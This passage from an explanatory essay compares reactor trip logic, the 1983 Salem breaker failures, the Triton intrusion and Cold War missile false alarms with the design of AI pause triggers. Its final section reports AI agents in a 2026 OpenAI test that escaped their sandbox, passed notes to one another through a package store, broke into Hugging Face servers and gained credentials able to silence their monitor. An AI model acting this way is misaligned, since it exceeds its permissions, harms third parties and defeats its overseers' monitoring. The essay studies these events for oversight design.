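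The theorem would matter for an AI pause trigger if several cloud providers had to count the votes separately and then all pause or all continue. A single trusted counter would avoid the need for agreement, but an attacker could then force or block a pause by compromising that counter alone. If a pause at only some providers is acceptable, each could act on its own count, as the reactor's two trains do.

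### Defences against false signals

A one-way link, sometimes called a data diode, lets readings leave the safety network but lets nothing back in. It is a digital counterpart to the reactor's isolation amplifiers. The FBI recommends one for any application that needs data from a safety system, and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) gives similar advice for industrial networks. At Petro Rabigh, a one-way link could have blocked the intruders' remote route, provided the engineering workstation was on the protected side with no other outside connection. Engineers would still need to bring in new programs, so the FBI also advises scanning every disc and USB drive first.

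Triconex controllers also have a physical key. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* confirms that Triton could install itself only when the key was in the "PROGRAM" position. The six controllers had been left in that position. Schneider Electric later told SecurityWeek that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed recommended procedures. According to Rhysider, the walk from the control room to a controller took ten minutes, and operators cleared a daily alarm about the keys without acting on it. Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) still recommends such an alarm, but the case suggests that an alarm alone is weak protection. A switch that returned to its safe position after an hour would not depend on anyone remembering to turn it back.

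To keep intruders out, the key also had to be in the right position before the attack. CISA found that once Triton was in the firmware, it accepted commands whatever the key's position. Turning the key back would not have locked the intruders out, because the lock depended on the software they had altered. A switch that physically disconnects the programming wire would still work after such a change.

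Hard-wired logic gives stronger protection because it has no program to replace. In the relay version of the Westinghouse system, changing the two-out-of-four voting rule would mean rewiring a cabinet. An attacker could still corrupt the sensors or any digital equipment that feeds the relays, but could not change the voting rule remotely. However, relays can handle only simple conditions. Classifying an AI agent's behaviour requires software, although relays could count the resulting votes and cut the power. A hard-wired manual switch is a cheaper protection against blocking, but operators who see only replayed normal readings have no reason to use it.

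Digital signatures can protect readings on their way from the sensor. The sensor attaches a code that depends on both the reading and a secret key, so the receiver can detect any alteration. To defeat a replay like Stuxnet's, each signed message also needs a time or a serial number, because an old reading keeps its valid signature. Signatures do not show that a reading is true, since someone who heats a temperature sensor with a lamp will get a correctly signed false reading. A corrupted receiver can also ignore the signatures.

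The secret signing key needs protection too. Later Triconex controllers can require signed programs, but CISA warned that the certificates needed for signing are on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them to sign malicious code. CISA called the measure a stop-gap at best. A plant could instead keep the key on a separate device that works only after a second engineer has checked the program.

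## Salem 1983: the automatic trip failed and the operators shut the reactor down

After the channels vote for a shutdown, a trip breaker has to open to carry it out. In February 1983 this step failed twice in little more than two days at Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor in New Jersey. Both times the sensors and voting logic worked, but neither trip breaker opened, and operators shut the reactor down by hand.

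### The nights of 22 and 25 February

Salem 1 was returning to full power after refuelling. At 9:55 p.m. on 22 February, with the reactor at 20% power, operators were moving some equipment to a different transformer when one electrical supply failed. The plant lost a coolant pump and control of the only main feedwater pump in use. Feedwater pumps refill the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. A minute later, the water in one steam generator had fallen to the trip setpoint, and the logic signalled both breakers to open.

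Neither breaker opened on the automatic signal. By coincidence, a supervisor had seen the trouble coming and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment as that signal. The operator pulled the handle off the switch by mistake and had to put it back, according to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), a paper for the NRC's commissioners. The manual signal still came only 3.6 seconds after the automatic one, the NRC (1983) told Senator Joseph Biden, and it opened the breakers.

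At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator again fell to the setpoint. The breakers stayed closed for about 25 seconds, until the operators tripped them by hand.

Even then the operators did not know that the protection system had failed, and they took about half an hour to realise it. They had decided to trip the reactor after checking the plant's condition themselves. Dircks reports that they had not been trained to interpret the trip alarms and had little faith in them. Their doubts had some basis, because later tests showed that a signal shorter than a hundredth of a second could set off the alarm without tripping the reactor.

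Nobody noticed the first failure until 26 February. The plant's computer had printed a timed list of events, but the staff who reviewed it checked only the order. The automatic signal came first and the breakers opened soon afterwards, as in a successful automatic trip. Only the timing showed that the breakers had responded to the manual signal, and no procedure required anyone to check it. The reviewers were also busy with the electrical fault. On the afternoon of 23 February the assistant general manager approved a restart, and the plant went back into service with two unreliable breakers. The company reread the printout only after the second failure and questions from the NRC.

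### A latch that stuck

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. When the logic cut power to the undervoltage attachment's coil, a latch released a lever, which lifted a bar and opened the breaker. The shunt trip's coil normally had no current, and opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, whereas the manual switch worked both devices. At Salem, friction jammed the latches in both undervoltage attachments, and the shunt trips opened the breakers.

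The fail-safe device was therefore the one that failed. Cutting the power had the intended effect on its coil, but a latch still had to move. The shunt trip needs power to work, so it is not fail-safe, and the plant's safety analysis did not credit it.

The same fault had caused a breaker at the Robinson plant in South Carolina to fail in a test in 1973. Westinghouse then advised its customers to clean and lightly lubricate the attachments, at first every six months. Salem's managers said they had never known of this advice. The plant did no preventive maintenance on the breakers between installing them in 1976 and January 1983, when one at its second reactor stuck and opened 25 minutes late.

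Technicians then serviced all the breakers at Unit 1 with a Westinghouse representative present, but he did not know of the 1974 advice either. The work order wrongly classified the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review it. NRC staff later listed the wrong lubricant among the possible causes of the failure, along with dirt, wear and years without lubrication. Both breakers had the same design and had gone through the same neglect and questionable repair.

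NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) records that single breakers had also failed at the Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie plants. None of those failures prevented a trip, because the other breaker still worked. Redundancy protected the reactors, but it also made a serious weakness shared by the breakers harder to notice, because each failure seemed to need only a minor repair.

### Testing the device as well as the vote

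A shutdown system can't be more reliable than the device that carries out the vote. Suppose a two-out-of-four vote misses 0.05% of emergencies, as in the earlier example with 5% of failures shared, and the pair of breakers fails to open 0.5% of the time. The whole system then misses about 0.55% of emergencies. Perfect voting would reduce that only to 0.5%, while halving the breakers' failure rate would reduce it to 0.3%.

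A stuck breaker gives no sign of its condition until someone tries to open it, so the test interval matters a great deal. Suppose hidden faults develop at a rate of f per year, and a test every T years finds and repairs them. Each fault lasts half an interval on average before the test finds it, so:

Fraction of time the device is out of action ≈ f × T / 2

For a breaker that develops such a fault once in ten years, the results are:

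| Time between tests | Chance that the breaker is stuck when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| Two months | 0.8% |
| One month | 0.4% |

Technicians at Salem tested each breaker every two months by tripping it through the undervoltage attachment, and both breakers worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. The formula assumes that a fault persists once it appears, but a latch that sticks only sometimes can pass a test and fail the next day.

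Technicians also opened the breakers every week through the shunt trip, but this did not test the device that the automatic signal used. The vibration from these openings may have damaged the latches. NRC staff thought wear from frequent use was the most likely cause of the failure, and they had the company test the shunt trips monthly instead.

A test that takes a measurement can give more warning than one that only records a pass or fail. According to Westinghouse, the bar in a new breaker normally took 20 to 28 ounces of force to lift, and never more than 31. One of Salem's breakers took 38. Westinghouse had set no minimum force for the lever that lifted the bar, so a weak lever and a stiff bar could each go unnoticed until both occurred in the same breaker. The NRC staff therefore asked Salem to measure both forces and to record how long each breaker took to open, so that technicians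 could see if it was slowing down.

Likewise, confirming that an AI pause trigger's alarms work and that it counts votes correctly would not show that it can stop an agent. Its operators would also need to revoke a running agent's credentials, check that the agent has stopped, and time how long this takes.

### A second way to open the breakers

In July 1983 the NRC sent the owners of every American power reactor *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (Generic Letter 83-28). The letter called for the automatic signal to operate the shunt trip as well in all pressurised water reactors that used such breakers. It also called for better maintenance, tests after repairs, and regular tests of the trip system while the reactor runs.

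The two devices complement each other. A dead battery disables the shunt trip but triggers the undervoltage attachment, while friction in the undervoltage latch does not affect the shunt trip. Using a different make of breaker might have helped less, because NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-04* (1983) reported that undervoltage attachments on General Electric breakers had also failed in tests.

Both devices open the same breaker, so a jam in the breaker can defeat both. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reports that, in records from 1986 to early 1991, the staff found several cases in which one device failed and the other did not, but only one breaker that neither device could open. Another breaker later failed to open fully in a test. The staff did not say how many times breakers had opened successfully, so these counts do not give a failure rate.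 The NRC still considered them sufficient grounds to drop its demand that owners test breakers to the end of their working lives.

At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole thought the NRC's response was too narrow and suggested that it look for shared failures in all reactor safety systems. The NRC did part of this by having plants find and check undervoltage attachments in their other safety systems, according to its *Issue 75*.

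### The rule on transients without scram

Engineers call a case like Salem an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. An ordinary upset occurs, such as the loss of a feedwater pump, and the control rods do not go in when they should. After the warnings of 1969 and 1973, the NRC and the industry argued for years about what plants should do. NRC staff proposed a rule in 1980. A group of 20 electricity companies called its requirements prohibitively expensive and proposed its own rule. In 1981 the NRC published three versions for comment, and most of the 39 replies favoured the companies' version or no rule at all. A new draft was about 95% complete when Salem's breakers failed.

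The failures did little harm at low power, but losing all the feedwater at full power would have been much more serious, because the steam generators would soon have boiled dry and stopped removing heat. In Westinghouse's simulation of this for Salem, the automatic trip signal came 33 seconds after the pumps stopped, and an operator who tripped the reactor 30 seconds later kept the pressure to about 2,350 psi. The NRC estimated that operators would have about a minute and a half from the loss of feedwater to keep the pressure below 3,200 psi, above which valves needed for emergency cooling might deform.

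If the manual switch had failed too, someone might have had to go to the breakers, two floors below the control room. The NRC allowed about a minute for this. Adding the 33 seconds before the signal and the 25 seconds the operators took on 25 February gives a total of roughly two minutes, which is too late. But the operators could also have tripped the turbine, which would have stopped it drawing steam and saved the water left in the steam generators. For a typical plant of this design, the NRC estimated a peak pressure of 3,650 psi if neither the reactor nor the turbine tripped, and about 2,700 psi if operators tripped the turbine within 30 seconds.

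The final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in 1984 and made this response automatic. Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that is separate from the trip system, and of a different kind, to trip the turbine and start the backup feedwater pumps. Plants built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, different system for dropping the rods. Westinghouse plants do not, so for them the rule mainly limits the damage from a failed trip.

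Boiling water reactors need a second way to insert the rods and a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons. The text at CustomsMobile also requires them to stop their recirculation pumps automatically. With less water flowing through the core, more of it turns to steam, which slows the chain reaction.

### What operators may do, and how soon

An operator who thinks a reactor is in danger may trip it at once, without a vote or anyone's permission. The automatic system also trips the reactor without human approval, whereas in missile warning people have to confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it.

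People are useful as a backup only if they act when the automatic system fails. Salem's old procedure called for a manual trip if the power stayed high or the rods did not go in, so operators first had to assess the plant's condition. The new procedure required them to trip the reactor as soon as the panels showed that the logic had signaled a trip. NRC staff accepted that this would cause a few needless shutdowns. Training was harder to fix. When the staff checked five operators' test papers, only one correctly listed all seven steps that operators had to memorize for the new procedure.

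A later NRC risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, put the chance of core damage at 0.23% for each of the two events, assuming a 10% chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. Without a manual trip, the same model would give 2.3%. Both figures are probably too high for Salem because the model did not account for the reactor's low power.

American rules set no single time after which a safety analysis may rely on operators to act, so the NRC's reviewers judge manual actions case by case. For example, a slow dilution of the boron in the reactor's water could restart the chain reaction. If operators have to stop the dilution, the guidelines say they should have at least 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of the safety margin, or 30 minutes during refuelling. If operators have to take over from a failed digital system, the reviewers look more closely when they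 would have less than 30 minutes to spare.

These allowances are long because operators spend most of the time working out what has happened. In a walk-through at Salem, NRC staff found that an operator could complete all the control room steps for a failed trip in less than half a minute. But the operators on duty on 25 February took half an hour to realise that the trip had failed.

People can also stop a safety system that is working. In March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stuck open after the reactor had tripped, and water escaped from the cooling circuit. Emergency pumps started automatically. But the pressuriser gauge showed the water level rising, and the operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely. A control room light added to the confusion because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it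 had closed. The operators cut back the emergency flow within minutes, while the core was losing water, and about half the core melted.

### Restarting after a trip

Restarting a reactor takes more people than stopping it, which one person can do. The plant's owner normally decides whether to restart, without asking the NRC. After the 1983 failures, Salem adopted a written procedure for making this decision. Two senior members of the shift review the event, and an instrument specialist checks the timings on the computer printout. If they know the cause and all the equipment worked properly, the operations manager may approve the restart. If either point is in doubt, a safety committee must investigate before the plant's general manager decides.

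The NRC asked other plants to adopt similar reviews. Its guidelines call for written restart criteria, named people with authority to decide, and a rule for when to bring in an independent reviewer. Plants must also preserve the physical evidence. Without these requirements, an owner under pressure to resume selling electricity could repair the most obvious fault and restart, much as Salem did on 23 February.

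In serious cases the NRC must also agree to the restart. An order, or a letter recording the owner's commitments, sets out what the plant must do before restarting. Under a later NRC manual, the head of the regional office sets up a panel to oversee the work. In the 1990s the Millstone, Salem and Cooper plants needed the NRC's approval to restart, according to *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress.

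Salem's owner agreed to keep both reactors shut until the NRC was satisfied. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation on 28 April 1983, nine weeks after the second failure, and the agency proposed a fine of $850,000. The commissioners allowed Unit 1 to restart, although one of them, Victor Gilinsky, doubted that the company had found and fixed the underlying causes. He also complained that the documents supporting the decision left out some of the most important safety violations.

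## US and Soviet missile warning: two kinds of sensor and a human decision

In missile warning, unlike in a reactor, instruments only raise the alarm. People decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it. American and Soviet officers had to make these decisions during several false alarms between 1979 and 1983.

The United States seeks confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor before accepting an attack warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes satellites that detect the infrared radiation from a burning missile engine shortly after launch, and ground radars that later track the missile itself. A patch of the Earth's surface that looks like a rocket flame to a satellite should not produce a radar echo, so one cause is unlikely to trigger false alarms in both. The military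 calls this approach "dual phenomenology". It combines signal diversity with a two-out-of-two rule, which keeps false alarms rare but misses an attack if either kind of sensor fails. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the American military still requires confirmation from both before a retaliatory launch.

Satellites detect a launch before radar does. A long-range missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach America. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the main radar network about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Radar could therefore take another 10 to 15 minutes to confirm a satellite warning, about half the time available.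 Missiles from submarines near the coast would have left less time.

Four command posts watched for an attack: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed the data from all the sensors and passed its results to the other three posts. For a submarine attack, an officer at SAC, which controlled the bombers, could therefore compare two displays, one fed directly by sensors and one by NORAD.

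When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
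|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The senators' count, which leaves it out, is probably right, because the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

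The four threat conferences each had a different cause. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. Test data caused the November alarm, and a faulty chip caused the one in June 1980. In March 1980 the missiles were real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that Soviet forces had fired four from a submarine site in training and that the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second kind of sensor could not have settled that case, because it would have confirmed only that missiles were flying.

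### How much a second alarm is worth

Real attacks are so rare that nearly all of a good sensor's alarms will be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and each sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. In a million days there will be 100 attacks. One sensor will detect 99 of them, but it will also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. Each alarm therefore has a 99 / (99 + 9,999) chance of being real, or about 1%.

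A second, independent sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so when both sound, the chance of a real event is about 50%. A third would leave 97 real alarms and one false one, or about 99%. In general, for k independent alarms:

Odds that the event is real = odds beforehand × (detection rate / false alarm rate)^k

Here the odds are (1 / 9,999) × 99^k. Each alarm multiplies them by 99, and each silent sensor that could have detected the event by then divides them by 99, so one alarm and one such silence cancel out.

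Shared faults undo most of this. If a fraction β of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that sets off all of them, the beta-factor model gives these chances that the event is real:

| Sensors in alarm | None shared | 1% shared | 10% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 50% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| Three | 99% | 49% | 9% | 1% |

If 10% of faults are shared, adding sensors cannot raise the figure above about 9%. A small shared fraction matters more when the real event is rarer, because even an unusual shared fault may be more common than an attack.

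### Test data on four screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the reserve centre showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The missiles were part of a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning appeared at all four centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. But all four screens depended on the same NORAD computers, so their agreement was no better evidence than a single screen, as in the last column of the table.

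Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), that the sensors' direct feeds were independent of the test data and showed nothing. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites and the radars that were working normally detected none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. The Pentagon centre's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that there was no attack.

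By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert, but according to PBS, Minuteman missile crews had received a preliminary warning.

Investigators never reproduced the fault. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not tell the Air Force whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was denied the funding. GAO reports that the separate test facility built after the alarm cost $16 million.

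### A failed chip and random twos

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

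At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The count jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to the senators' report, SAC had telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, but six minutes after the first warning it showed 2,020 long-range missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed. Brown gave Carter these numbers and timings in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

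Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. NORAD's own screen was also clear because its data took a different route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false, because there were no sensor detections, the sequence made no sense, and the screens did not match.

The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference set off preparations of its own, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

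On 6 June, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when it recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Duty officers held a missile display conference two minutes after the first display. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the warning, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

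The random numbers made these alarms easier to reject than the one in November. A false alarm is harder to recognise when every screen shows the same coherent attack, which is what anyone forging a warning would try to produce.

Checking the lines continuously was sensible because silence would reveal a dead cable, but it was a mistake to use a format in which a small fault looked like an attack. NORAD switched to messages without missile counts and added a screen that showed what it was sending. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. In 1985 GAO found that the system was still reporting false events.

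### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, one after another, but ground radars showed no attack. According to Russia Matters, the satellite Cosmos 1382 had registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as rocket flames.

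*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) quotes a Washington Post interview in which Petrov said the system had already alerted the general staff automatically. Petrov described 15 seconds of shock and "a funny feeling in my gut". In less than five minutes he reported a false alarm. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), he could not be sure until about 23 minutes after the warning, when the missiles should have landed but had not.

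One satellite had misread the same kind of reflection five times, so the five reported launches were not independent pieces of evidence. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence too. If Soviet radars lagged behind the satellites by as much as American ones did, they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes even in a real attack. Petrov's better argument was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He expected a real attack to be massive.

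It is uncertain how close this came to war. Petrov's job was to report, and other people would have decided whether to launch. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have fired on a warning alone, before any missile had landed.

### When a machine may act without approval

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on what each mistake would cost:

Act if the chance of a real event exceeds: cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

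A false scram may lose a few days of electricity. If failing to scram when needed is 10,000 times as bad, the reactor should scram even when the chance of danger is only 1 in 10,000, and a single alarm in the earlier example would be more than enough. Reactors still require two votes because the second usually arrives at once, so requiring it does almost no harm. Waiting for a person could take longer than is safe.

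Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. If firing on a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as failing to fire promptly in a real attack, firing requires 99.9% confidence that the attack is real, which is more than the 99% that three independent alarms provide. The calculation would also have to include possibilities that no sensor measures, such as a training launch that looks like an attack, and this is a good reason to require human approval.

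Reversibility is therefore a useful test for automatic action. If people can easily undo a step, the system can take it on weak evidence and let them check afterwards. American procedures roughly followed this pattern. One suspicious display was enough to start the bombers' engines, a threat conference could send up a command plane, and only the president could order a nuclear launch. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defence secretary stressed that "nothing irreversible was done". A short AI pause that people can lift is also fairly easy to reverse, so a system could trigger one on weak evidence.

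Reversible steps can still have irreversible effects if other people react to them. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own alert level, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

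The main argument for launching quickly is that waiting may also be irreversible, because incoming missiles could destroy the ones on the ground. In the late 1970s, American planners adopted an option to launch while under attack. William Odom, then a military aide at the White House, objected in a memo that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, later argued that the option had weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before launching.

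The Soviet Union's answer in the 1980s was Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Requiring explosions was cautious, because they are far stronger evidence of an attack than a radar echo. But Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left the decision to so few people and automated so much of the rest.

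### How well people confirm in a hurry

Human approval helps only if people have time to think and something to check. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon telephoned Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm from a radar, but it left him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

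The former CIA director Robert Gates described an even closer call in his memoirs. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates linked this to the alarm of 9 November, but that one happened in the daytime, and the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so the details may be unreliable.

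The June alarms also show that people can act on a machine's warning even when they doubt it. Brown told Carter that duty officers knew from the start that the warnings were probably false, yet SAC started its engines both times. The officers' instructions required an alert on any indication of attack, so their doubts had little effect. Hart and Goldwater asked whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether the staff had enough training to balance checklists against their own judgement. They also asked whether the staff would have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy could exploit such a weakness by causing false alarms to hide a real attack.

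People did catch every one of these errors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it", and NORAD's officers told Hart that they had thought the November warning very probably false almost from the start. This is evidence for human confirmation, but there isn't much of it. Four correct decisions in four serious alarms are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%. Adding the 147 conferences on possible threats would lower that limit to about 2%, but most of those were probably much easier to judge.

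The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that conditions had also been favourable. If Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

The American officers also had direct sensor data to compare with the false displays. A person who sees only the same screen as everyone else adds little. Suppose two independent sensors agree, making the chance of a real attack about 50%, and a person must approve the warning. If that person accepts every real warning but only one false warning in ten, approval raises the chance to 91%. If deference or haste makes the person accept half of the false warnings, approval raises the chance only to 66%. If the person accepts every warning, the chance stays at about 50%.

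The Jamestown Foundation warns that China's military may weaken its own two-source check by trying to react faster and combine data from several sensors. Combined data may be more accurate on average, but if software merges the data before anyone sees them, officers can no longer notice that the satellites and radars disagree with the warning, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

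## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the shutdown rules proposed that year

In July 2026, AI agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and some of them went looking for the test answers on other companies' computers. Both companies published accounts detailed enough to work out which alarms sounded, how people responded, and whether a rule requiring two signals would have stopped the agents in time.

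### The timeline

During the test, called ExploitGym, the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers with little or no internet access. They could still reach an internal store of software packages. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving one another notes in this store and had later found a way to reach the internet through it.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and other accounts by the two companies.

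| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices both the internet access and the notes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity has crashed the store, another alert leads OpenAI to take it offline |
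| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

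The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs, but Hugging Face was the first to stop the agents. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

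Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI's network led to the investigation that revealed the connection. OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files. When they called Hugging Face to report this, it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

As at Salem, a decision to shut down did not mean that everything had stopped, and stopping the models completely took another ten days. OpenAI began halting the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

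### Whether two signals would have agreed in time

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the store as a message board and as a route into the research network. They still advised that the run did not need to stop. At OpenAI, an alert led to a halt only if the people on call judged it serious enough, whereas in a reactor a pressure reading above the setpoint counts as a vote to trip regardless of the operators' judgment.

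Suppose instead that each of five warnings had counted as a vote: the team's observation in late May, OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and Hugging Face's detection by 13 July. If a pause needed two votes, its timing would have depended on the coincidence window:

| Coincidence window | First two votes to agree | Pause, relative to the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 13 July and 19 July | 8 days after |
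| Ten days | 27 June and 5 July | 6 days before |
| Votes last until someone resets them | Late May and 27 June | 14 days before |

A one-week window would have been useless because the earlier warnings came at least eight days apart. Votes that stay active, like a half trip at Peach Bottom, would have worked best. Even a rule requiring three such votes would have paused the agents on 5 July.

A monitoring tool on a large research network also raises alerts about harmless activity, so these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. The harmless alerts would combine with one another too, and without knowing how often that happened, nobody can say how many false pauses the longer windows would have caused.

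The warnings were only partly independent. OpenAI's first three came from different kinds of evidence: people watching an agent, a network monitoring tool, and a service that had crashed. Despite this signal diversity, the same company had to interpret all three and pass them on. The late-May observation did not have its full effect because the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

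By 19 July the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with such credentials might be able to silence the tool monitoring it. Hugging Face's alarms were protected from that kind of interference because they ran on equipment outside OpenAI and Hugging Face's staff responded to them.

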